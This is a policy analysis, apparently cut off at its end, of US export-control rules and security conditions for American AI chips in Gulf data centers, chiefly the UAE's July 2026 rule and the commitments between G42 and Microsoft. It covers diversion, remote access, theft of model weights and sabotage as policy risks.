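# Security conditions on frontier AI data centers in the Gulf and other countries outside the United States

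## What is at stake when frontier AI hardware sits in another country?

American technology companies and their partners are building some of the world's largest AI data centers outside the United States, especially in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Most of the chips in these sites are American designs, and the US government controls where they may go. Since 2024 it has approved large shipments to the Gulf and asked for security commitments in return. These commitments cover who runs the sites, who may enter them or rent the machines, and how the companies will show that the chips are still there. Some are conditions in export licenses, others are clauses in contracts between companies, and a few are voluntary.

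### What the buildings contain

An AI data center is a very large building full of servers, with the power supply, cooling and fast networking that let thousands of them work on one job. The chips are the most expensive part. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) describes them as semiconductors built for parallel computation, which means doing many small calculations at once. Both training and running an AI model require this. In export law, an "advanced AI chip" is a processor powerful enough to fall under US controls, such as Nvidia's GB300.

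The AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi would have 5 gigawatts of electrical capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Just Security's 2025 analysis *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* estimated that the campus could eventually hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. The largest AI cluster then running, Elon Musk's Colossus in Tennessee, had 200,000 high-end chips.

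The other valuable asset in the building is the trained AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other hardware without repeating the training. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

The United States controls the chips because of China. Since October 2022, it has tightened the rules step by step to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for advanced models, both military and civilian, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the rules. It issues export licenses, which permit the shipment of a controlled item to a particular recipient and can include conditions. Diversion means moving chips to a person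 or place that the rules forbid. Remote access means using chips over a network without possessing them, as cloud customers do.

### Who does what at a site

Ownership and control of a data center are often divided among several parties. One company may own the land and the building, and another the chips. A third, the operator, administers the servers and decides who gets an account. A fourth may have developed the AI model that runs on the servers, and the customers who pay to use the servers or the model are another group. Sometimes one company fills several of these roles.

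Two Saudi projects involving Humain, a state-owned AI company, show how much the split matters. In the first, Amazon's cloud division is to run the servers and services, while Humain builds and runs language models there. In the second, Humain is to operate Nvidia chips in what the partners call AI factories. Although the country and the local partner are the same, an American company is to administer the machines in only the first project. In Microsoft's UAE arrangement, as Chavez describes it, the Emirati company G42 owns and runs the data center, and Microsoft runs its Azure cloud service inside it.

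An American company's name on a contract can therefore suggest more or less control over the chips than the company has. Just Security's analysis describes a possible arrangement in which G42 owns an entire cluster and American companies only hold exclusive rights to rent their portions. Those companies would control the machines day to day, but if relations broke down, G42 would be well placed to gather all the chips into a single national project.

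The same few names recur on the Gulf side. G42 is the UAE's leading AI company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls it (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Core42 is G42's cloud-computing subsidiary, and Khazna, also part of the G42 group, builds data centers. MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala helped found in 2024, and it is also under Sheikh Tahnoun. Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it.

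Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion minority stake in G42 in 2024. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and Oracle, which rents out computing power, are American partners in Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus.

### Five dangers

Critics of these projects often speak of "security" as if it were one thing. At least five different things can go wrong.

The most familiar risk is that someone diverts the chips to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling servers to China, allegedly worth more than $300 million (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Prosecutors say that he and others bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore, with false papers naming permissible end users.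 *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that one order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or some $280,000 each. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, the smugglers relied on false shipping documents and did not need to break into a data center, and guards at the stated destination could not have stopped them because the servers were not there.

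The second danger is that a barred user rents chips that stay where they should be. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). US authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which would be an instance of the first danger. The company denies breaking export rules, according to *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026).

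For years, renting computing power was the obvious gap in the controls, because the rules were written for physical shipments and didn't cover customers who logged in from abroad. In November 2026, BIS moved to close this gap with a rule that it said was meant to stop buyers from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

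Third, somebody may copy a model's weights. Suppose an American developer places its newest model on servers in the Gulf to give customers there quick answers. A technician with administrator rights copies the file to a drive, or sends it out over the network in small pieces. An inspector who checks the chips and the customer list the next morning would find nothing wrong. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank whose researchers toured a G42 data center in late 2024, warned that hosting weights abroad raises the risk of such theft, particularly where a site's security is weak. Export law offers less help than one might expect, because the November 2026 rule also removed the control category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025.

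Another risk is sabotage by people or equipment already inside the data center. An employee could disable the cooling, or a supplier could leave a hidden way into a network switch and use it years later. Both cases are hypothetical, but G42 has spent heavily to guard against the second. Under American pressure, it removed equipment made by the Chinese technology company Huawei from its data centers. One G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the scrapped Chinese hardware was worth $1.7–2 billion, though another admitted that much of it had already lost considerable value. Microsoft officials said their own staff had watched the removal.

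But one company removing its Chinese equipment does not stop others from working with Chinese suppliers. The state-owned telecommunications company e&, which CSIS listed as owning 40% of Khazna, signed a memorandum with Huawei in February 2024 on energy-efficient networks, including data centers. CSIS could not determine whether that work would involve any American-operated site.

The fifth danger is that a foreign power attacks the site or the host government takes it. Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Seizure is so far hypothetical. Just Security lists steps that Gulf states might take, from freezing payments to trying to take control of the chips, if they came to think the bargain was unfair or AI was too important to leave to others.

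### Why one lock does not fit every door

A measure that works well against one of these dangers may do nothing about another. Fences, guards and cameras make it hard to steal a server, but they don't stop a barred customer from renting it from another continent. Identity checks address that problem but don't protect the building from a missile. Encrypting a model's weights makes a copied file unreadable to a thief, but the chips are worth just as much to a smuggler. Putting an American company in charge of the servers probably helps with renting and copying, because that company opens the accounts and picks the administrators. It helps much less if the host country sends soldiers to seize the data center.

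Security measures sometimes conflict. After the Iranian strikes, Emirati officials began to consider spreading the Abu Dhabi project over several locations so that no single attack could cripple it. That seems sensible against missiles, but it would also mean more gates to guard, more staff to vet and watch, and more network links between sites to monitor.

The dangers also differ in how much of the harm can be undone if it is discovered late. An operator that finds a barred customer can close the account the same day, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained. Smuggled chips keep working for years, and nobody can recover copied weights. A missile destroys capacity without giving the attacker any technology, whereas seized machines may still run for someone else. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a site is "secure" without specifying whom it is secure against and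 what is being protected.

### Why build there, and why Washington agrees

The main reason for companies to place chips abroad despite these risks is electricity. AI companies need very large amounts of it soon, and in the United States permits and power supply delay construction. The Gulf states have surplus energy and governments that can move projects forward quickly. The Abu Dhabi campus is planned to use a mix of nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

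The same announcement cites demand as a reason to build in the UAE, since nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers, close enough for a quick response. Being close to users matters when a model is answering them, but very little during training, which can happen wherever there is power. A site that mainly trains models therefore gains little from having users nearby.

The Gulf also attracts AI companies with money. Its state funds can pay for data centers and invest in the companies that use them. MGX was among the first funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program inside the United States. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public-sector uses of AI, while funds in the region were reportedly discussing taking part in a financing round of $20–30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy,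 government, investment*). A company whose landlord and investors are so closely connected has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with its host, which may make it slower to complain about a lapse in security.

Washington's own reasons have more to do with China. The CSIS researchers describe the UAE as a "swing state", a country that could build its AI industry on either American or Chinese technology. The deals rest on the theory that access to the better chips, with conditions attached, will draw such countries to the American side. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centers in the United States. Its ambassador in Washington said "We are not hedging" in a statement on the UAE Embassy's page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

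There are reasons to doubt the case for putting frontier AI hardware in the Gulf. China was still the UAE's largest trading partner at the time of CSIS's assessment, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, but they reportedly went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, has called for keeping the chips in democratic countries. Others object that being able to build easily in the Gulf reduces the pressure to fix permitting and power supply in the United States.

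It is also not obvious that China could have supplied the chips if Washington had refused. In May 2025 Malaysia announced what would have been the first deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, with 3,000 chips. The UAE was under discussion to receive 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. Chavez thought later that year that China was advancing fast and that the American advantage might not last. Still, the shortage of Chinese chips weakens the argument that the United States had to sell, and it suggests that, at least in 2025, American officials were in a good position to insist on strict terms.

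Those terms have since loosened in the UAE. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS ended the license requirement, effective July 10, 2026, for advanced AI chips going to Emirati government agencies and to named companies including G42, Core42, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Other recipients in the country still need a license.

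## How do US export rules attach conditions, and what changed in July 2026?

The exporter, which might be Nvidia or a company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips, applies to BIS for a license, naming the recipient and the intended use. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as a duty to report where the chips are installed. The conditions bind the license holder, who usually passes them on to the buyer in a contract. US law keeps the terms of individual licenses confidential, so outsiders learn about them only when a company or an official discloses them.

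BIS can also put conditions into a regulation by publishing a standard. A company that meets the standard can receive chips without a new license for every shipment. Both methods depend on a license requirement, because companies accept the conditions in return for permission. If a recipient needs no license and its exemption carries no duties, BIS cannot use either method to impose conditions. G42, Microsoft and the other approved entities in the UAE have been in this position since July 2026.

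### Licenses from 2023, and an alternative from 2024

The US extended its chip controls to the UAE and other countries in 2023, a year after imposing them on China, because US officials worried that China could get chips through intermediaries, according to Fortune's *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over a Million Leading Nvidia Chips* (2025).

BIS made the extension using country groups that already existed in the EAR, the US export regulations. The chip rules covered groups D:1 (national-security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under US arms embargo, including China). The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in D:4. An Emirati data center therefore needed a license for its chips because the UAE was on a list meant to control missile technology. This became awkward in 2026, when BIS wanted to take the UAE off that list without lifting the license requirement for every chip buyer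 in the country.

In October 2024 BIS began letting companies apply to become Data Center Validated End Users, or Data Center VEUs. Once BIS had vetted a company, suppliers could ship to its data centers without applying for a license each time. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulation as it stood in June 2026, lists what an applicant must submit. Along with corporate information such as ownership, addresses and the items wanted, the applicant must describe the data center's security, including who can enter the building and log in to the servers, how the operator records their activity, and how it keeps Chinese equipment out. It must also state how much computing power each intended use requires and disclose any dealings with the governments and militaries of D:5 countries. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign a statement that it will follow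 the rules and admit US officials for on-site reviews.

In January 2025 BIS split the VEU scheme into two kinds. A "universal" VEU, open to companies based in the United States or a short list of allies, could use its status in many countries. A "national" VEU, the kind an Emirati company would have needed, could receive chips only in the country BIS had authorized. Applicants for national status also had to name their current and potential customers and explain how they could prove that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to secure servers nearby. The applicant's government needed an arrangement with Washington as well. If either government cancelled it, BIS could withdraw the company's status, which gave the host state a reason to care how the data center was run.

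### The Diffusion Rule's security standard

The January 2025 changes were part of a much larger regulation, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), the rule created a worldwide license requirement for the most powerful AI chips and gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply.

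The rule also set the most detailed security standard that the US government has published for AI data centers abroad, and companies that wanted VEU status had to meet it. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces it in full. For example, server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or a perimeter intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. The operator needed equipment to detect tampering and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. It also had to track the chips in transit and report any theft or loss to BIS within 30 days.

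For computer security, BIS required sites to meet requirements in line with FedRAMP High, which federal agencies use for their most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Operators also had to vet everyone with access. They could not give unescorted entry to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another D:5 country, and they had to look more closely at people who had worked for companies based in those countries. Operators also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from such companies.

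The strictest clauses concerned model weights. The weights of the most advanced models had to sit on machines that no other organization used, and the operator had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to replace that connection with a narrow interface that allowed only defined tasks, such as answering prompts. Extracting a two-terabyte model in six months takes about 127 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home internet connections. Operators needed BIS's permission to train such models outside the United States and the listed allies, but they could run them there for customers.

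Twice a year, the operator had to give BIS a count of its chips at each facility, including those it had lost, broken, moved or resold. A company that broke the rules could lose its status in one country or everywhere.

BIS also let a universal VEU place at most 25% of its total computing power outside the United States and the listed allies, and at most 7% in any one country outside that group. An American company had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. The planned Abu Dhabi campus might eventually hold 2.5 million chips. For a single company to fill it under the 7% limit, the company would have needed almost 36 million identical chips worldwide. The campus would therefore have needed many different owners, or separate permission from BIS.

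### What survived May 2025

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime. As of the summer of 2026, the rule had not been legally rescinded, since Covington noted then that BIS had still not removed it from the code. Many accounts, including Chavez's, call it rescinded because of the announcement and the halt in enforcement. Kessler told Congress on July 14, 2026, that the administration no longer planned a replacement and would concentrate on other new rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

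The table shows how practice differs from the text of the rules. The EAR classify the top tier of AI chips as 3A090.a and a weaker tier as 3A090.b.

| Rule | Text in the code, mid-2026 | What BIS does with it |
|---|---|---|
| License requirement for top-tier chips | Covers the whole world | Enforces it for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, for companies with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and for unlisted recipients in the UAE |
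| License requirement for weaker-tier chips | Covers groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and, since July 2026, the UAE by name | Enforces it, with an exemption for approved entities in the UAE |
| Data Center VEU application rules | Present, with the January 2025 additions | Requires the information only from companies that apply |
| Supplement No. 10 security standard and limits on compute abroad | Present in full in August 2026 | Does not enforce it, as part of the Diffusion Rule |

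BIS's decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also created a gap that it had to fix a year later. Before 2025, a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country needed a license for AI chips because of where its parent was based. The Diffusion Rule made that test unnecessary for top-tier chips, since everyone in the world would need a license for them, and the regulatory text kept the test only for the weaker tier. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, the text no longer clearly covered top-tier chips for a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS said it reads the test as covering both tiers. An amendment would be a firmer legal basis than this interpretation of an awkward text.

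While the published standard went unused, BIS kept attaching conditions to individual licenses, including some held by Microsoft. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved large shipments to G42 and Humain, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", quoted in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The department did not publish the requirements. The best public clue is a G42 press release, carried as AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. G42 wrote that its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of security and compliance controls it designed itself, would govern the chips and had approval under BIS guidelines. Outsiders cannot tell from this how closely the license conditions resembled Supplement No. 10.

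Washington apparently bargained over investment as well as security. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly withheld its approval until it had pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. By July 2026, G42 had received only a first batch of the chips.

### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE from groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 to A:5, the most favorable group. For most sensitive goods, this makes more license exceptions available, which are standing permissions to export without applying for a license. The broadest, Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), covers some military items, commercial satellites and equipment for civil nuclear power, among other things. To use it, the exporter and recipient must complete certifications and keep records.

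If BIS had stopped there, every company in the UAE could have bought AI chips freely, unless it had a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. This is because BIS does not enforce the destination-based chip requirement for countries in A:5. So it kept the requirement for the UAE specifically and exempted the recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740. (The similarly numbered supplement on VEU applications belongs to Part 748.) In the Federal Register, BIS set out three classes of approved entity:

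- Agencies of the UAE government, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, can receive chips without a license and use STA. State-owned corporations do not qualify, and neither do the agencies' contractors and grantees.
- G42, including its subsidiary G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 can receive chips without a license but cannot use STA. Their approval runs out on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts.
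- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries, can do both.

The approvals for the government and the American companies have no end date. The Emirati armed forces now have license-free access to advanced AI chips for as long as the rule remains in effect, though most of the public debate has been about G42.

The list of approved companies omits Khazna, which builds data centers for the G42 group, and BIS approved subsidiaries as a class only for the American companies. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, is also missing and still needs a license, although BIS wrote that it intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX. The license requirement covers transfers inside the UAE as well as imports, so even an approved company such as G42 would need a license before passing a rack of servers to an unlisted Emirati bank.

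Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must notify the applicant within another five days. The Defense Department has no stated role in the decision. This may matter because, according to Fortune, some Pentagon officials doubted in 2025 that G42 would fully cut its ties with China. BIS wrote that it would judge companies seeking STA on their "compliance capabilities and track record", along with US security and foreign policy interests. But it published no security checklist for new recipients of chips, and the rule doesn't require them to meet the old one.

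The license requirement for unlisted Emirati buyers has a different legal basis depending on the chip. For weaker chips, BIS amended the code to name the UAE. For the top-tier chips that the new data centers use, it left the code unchanged and explained its position in the rule's preamble, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) pointed out. There it relies on the worldwide license requirement from the Diffusion Rule, so the administration is controlling these buyers' access to the best chips by selectively enforcing a regulation it had announced it would abolish. If BIS ever deletes that regulation, it will have to write a new requirement for the UAE or let those buyers purchase the chips without a license.

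Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) disputes press reports that the rule made military goods and AI hardware license-free. It says BIS widened access to license exceptions for recipients it approves by name and left the underlying controls in place. That correction is fair for military goods and satellites, but the press was closer to the truth on AI chips, because a company on the list needs neither a license nor a license exception to receive them.

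BIS noted that the American companies could use STA to bring in security equipment for their data centers, such as thermal imaging cameras. Microsoft must therefore meet STA's conditions to import a camera that guards the chips, but the rule attaches no comparable conditions to the chips themselves.

### G42's deadline

The approval of G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days, from July 10, 2026 to April 6, 2027. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the end date as April 10, but the rule gives it as April 6 both times it appears.

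It is less certain what the companies must do by then. BIS wrote in the preamble that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline, they will have to apply to keep their status, but as Morgan Lewis noted, it did not define the phrase. It could mean having an American majority shareholder, an American headquarters, or just registration in Delaware. Under the binding note in Supplement No. 8, which does not mention nationality, the approval expires automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Read literally, the note means G42 could lose its approval even after becoming American if BIS did nothing, and BIS could extend the approval even if G42 stayed Emirati. G42 could also apply through the 30-day procedure like any other company. The deadline gives Washington some leverage, but the administration can waive it at any time.

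G42 seems to be taking it seriously. Bloomberg reported on September 4, 2026 that its executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026), which relayed the report, the options include an American majority shareholder or a new entity in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks. It already has American investors, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, but American control would be new.

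Whether that would make the data centers more secure depends on which option G42 picks. A majority owner in the United States could appoint the managers, and US authorities could act against it directly if something went wrong. A new holding company would change much less if the same people kept running the same servers. If the approval lapses, new license-free shipments will stop, but the lapse won't bring back chips that have already arrived.

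### Cloud customers, older chips and Part 744

The exemption applies only when the ultimate consignee and all end users are on the list. Egan and colleagues tell exporters to check every end user, not just the purchaser. This raises the question of whether cloud customers, such as a software company in Berlin that rents time on a server G42 owns, count as end users.

The BIS rule does not say whether a cloud customer counts as an end user, but the better reading is that a cloud customer does not. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, and a cloud customer never receives the chip. The VEU rules support this reading because they treat the operator of the data center as the "validated end-user", and BIS asks separately for a list of its customers. If cloud customers did count, Microsoft could use its license-free chips to serve only the UAE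 government and the nine other approved companies, which would defeat the purpose of the exemption.

A harder case is an unlisted company that leases an entire hall of servers for several years and sends its own administrators to run them. The company doesn't own the chips, but it has something close to possession. An exporter who knows about such a lease would be wise to ask BIS before shipping.

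The rule does not mention the conditions on chips that G42 and others had received under license before July 2026. However, under section 750.7(i) of the EAR, a general provision older than the AI chip controls, license conditions stop binding the exporter and the foreign recipient once the items can be shipped without a license. The government can still punish earlier violations. Approved entities therefore seem no longer to owe the duties attached to their earlier chips. Just Security reaches a similar conclusion about one important group of conditions, the limits on Chinese customers' remote access, arguing that the licenses containing them no longer apply.

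The July exemption depends on who receives a chip, and BIS has not explained how a provision about items works with an exemption for named recipients. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advised exporters to assess whether existing licensed shipments "can now be restructured" under a license exception, and a company should probably check and document this before it drops a condition. It is also unclear whether the old duties would revive if G42's approval expired in April, and nothing in the July rule provides for it. Contractual promises between companies, such as those in Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42, don't lapse when a license does.

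Part 744 of the EAR, which restricts dangerous uses and users wherever they are, still applies to everyone, including the approved entities. Covington lists the prohibitions that matter most for AI chips. Exporters still need a license to supply a company based in China or another D:5 country, or one whose ultimate parent is based there, even if the company operates in Abu Dhabi. They may also need one if they know that someone will use the chips to train an AI model for such a company and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who support such training may need a license too. "Knowledge" includes having reason to know, so an exporter cannot avoid these rules by refusing to look. According to Morgan Lewis, it is also still illegal to help someone else break the rules, or to deal in an item while aware of a high probability that a violation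 has occurred or will occur.

These prohibitions are serious, but they are a poor substitute for license conditions. Part 744 forbids certain outcomes but does not require an operator to post guards, vet technicians or count its chips twice a year, and it gives BIS no regular reports that could reveal a violation. The training provision also had a wide gap when BIS issued the July rule. It did not cover a Chinese company that rented Emirati servers to build an ordinary commercial chatbot, unless someone knew of a link to weapons or military intelligence.

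### Did Washington give up oversight for little?

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy make the most developed case against the July rule in Just Security. They argue that G42 can now buy chips by the million and host frontier models without the security conditions on earlier shipments, and that the US government has lost visibility and legal authority. They write that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return and offered no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations saw "massive national security risks" in the rule and predicted that it would slow data center construction in the United States, as quoted in MENA Startup Digest's *US Scraps AI Chip Export Curbs for UAE, Supercharging G42’s Gigawatt-Scale Ambitions*.

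The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons in the rule and in a press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Most of these reasons have little to do with data centers. BIS cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for American military operations, including Operation Epic Fury against Iran, and its commitment to match its AI investments at home with investments in the United States. On security, BIS said that the UAE has become a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and has committed to preventing diversion, and that BIS keeps an export control officer in the country who works with local authorities.

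An officer in the country is useful against smuggling because he or she can visit a warehouse or ask Emirati customs about a suspicious shipment. It is less clear how an officer could replace the lost conditions on remote users and model weights. An officer touring a data center could not tell who was logged in to the servers without the operator's records. The old license conditions could require a company to provide those records, and BIS did not explain what would require it now.

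The companies say they'll keep up their safeguards anyway. G42 welcomed the rule in a statement on its website and promised to maintain "rigorous safeguards". Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reported Core42's view that the change would improve security, and that its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, had called some of the commentary on it "inaccurate". At a dinner in Washington a month before the rule, Al Kaissi had stressed the need for a "verified" control regime that covers export controls, cybersecurity and physical security, according to *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* (U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, 2026).

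There is reason to think the companies mean it, at least for now. G42 has already paid for much of its compliance system. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had also agreed to build monitoring that would let US officials confirm that nobody was using its clusters in breach of the export rules. Its April deadline gives it a strong reason to behave well. But these incentives can change. The deadline will pass, and the government agencies and American companies on the list never had one. If an approved entity decided next year that a safeguard was too expensive, BIS could threaten to remove the entity from the list, but could no longer cite a broken license condition.

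The critics also overstate some things. The UAE as a whole did not get free access to chips, because unlisted companies still need licenses. The previous system was also weaker than the complaints about its loss might suggest. The public never saw the conditions of late 2025, BIS was not enforcing the one detailed standard it had published, and few chips had arrived under the new licenses, so there had been little time to find out whether those conditions worked. It's fair to say that Washington gave up a legal power over the most important recipients and, unless G42 comes under American ownership, got no comparable power in exchange, but it's harder to judge how much security it gave up.

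The president's family has business ties to Emirati officials and companies, which makes it harder to accept the stated reasons for the decision. Four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, officials and entities linked to the UAE invested $500 million in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, according to a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee. The UAE's national security adviser, who also controls G42, backed the investment, which bought 49% of the company. The staff counted at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE. Separately, MGX used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, as CNBC reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the July rule and called for Commerce Secretary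 Howard Lutnick to testify about it.

Helberg had rejected the suggestion of a link in February, when Democrats raised it over the earlier chip approvals. He argued that the suggestion assumed the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, whereas the United States wants to export AI chips. TNW noted that no one had made a finding of improper conduct. The timing doesn't prove causation, and there was a strategic case for closer ties with the UAE before Trump took office. The Biden administration made it a Major Defense Partner in 2024. The sentence about MGX is still hard to explain on security grounds, because BIS promised favorable treatment to one named company with a financial connection to the president's family and gave no reason for singling it out.

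Other governments will probably ask for the same terms as the UAE. Just Security expects requests from Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states, and Morgan Lewis advised clients to treat the UAE rule as the likely template. The July rule did not ease the rules for Saudi Arabia, which is still in country group D:4. Saudi Arabia's Humain needs a license for its advanced chips, and BIS can attach conditions to it.

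## What did Microsoft and G42 promise, and how is it carried out?

G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are the only Emirati companies on the list of companies that can receive advanced AI chips without a license. In January 2024, two and a half years before BIS gave them that status, the chairman of a congressional committee wanted the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting G42. From 2023 on, G42 made promises to the US government in private and to Microsoft in a contract. The public has not seen the text of either set of promises.

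### Why Washington distrusted G42

In a letter on January 3, 2024, Mike Gallagher, chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to examine whether G42 and 13 companies linked to it belonged on the Entity List, the US blacklist for exports. He wrote that G42 maintained relationships with Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI, some of whose subsidiaries were already on the list. He also alleged that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was affiliated with a network of companies that supported the Chinese military's technology programs and human rights abuses. Gallagher warned that American hardware and software could reach these partners through G42, but gave no example of this happening.

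Some of the suspicion concerned Emirati spying rather than China. Xiao had held leading positions at a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati company that made spyware. He also led a firm involved in launching ToTok, a messaging app that US intelligence agencies considered an Emirati spying tool, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*.

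In 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to make its own assessment of whether G42 could be trusted, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by The Jerusalem Post. Gannon examined the company's leaders, partners and security practices, then began relaying to Emirati officials what Washington wanted G42 to change. This seems to have worked, but it meant that Gannon was both assessing G42 and helping it pass the assessment.

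G42 began by selling its Chinese investments. A G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the company had "willingly" sold its stakes in TikTok's owner ByteDance and two other Chinese companies in November 2023. Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) dates the divestment to February 2024 and attributes it to American pressure. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi investment firm Lunate takes on AI firm G42's China fund* (2024) later reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi company, had taken over managing G42's China fund, which held stakes in units of ByteDance and the retailer JD.com. Sheikh Tahnoun's private investment firm owns both G42 and Lunate's parent company, so the holdings stayed within his group of companies. G42 had reached a secret deal with the Biden administration in 2023 to turn away from China. The deal's terms are unknown, so outsiders cannot tell whether the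 transfer broke it.

The transfer probably matters less for the data centers than it might seem. A minority stake in ByteDance doesn't give ByteDance access to Emirati servers, though it does give Sheikh Tahnoun a financial interest in good relations with China. Chinese equipment inside the buildings was a more direct danger, and G42 scrapped it while Microsoft staff watched. The CSIS researchers found it peculiar that China had not publicly objected, as it had when other countries removed Huawei equipment, and wondered whether the two governments had a quiet understanding. The lack of a public objection is weak evidence of one, since China had other reasons to avoid a quarrel with a large trading partner.

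Getting rid of Huawei was a large part of the deal's appeal for the White House. Its technology adviser, Tarun Chhabra, called Microsoft's partnership with G42 a "positive development" because it offered an alternative to the Chinese company (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*).

### What the 2024 agreement contains

Microsoft announced its investment in G42 in April 2024. It also said that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board and that G42 would move its data platform and other important systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Axios noted that Microsoft would get much of its money back as G42 paid for these services. Raimondo helped broker the deal and traveled to the UAE twice to discuss security.

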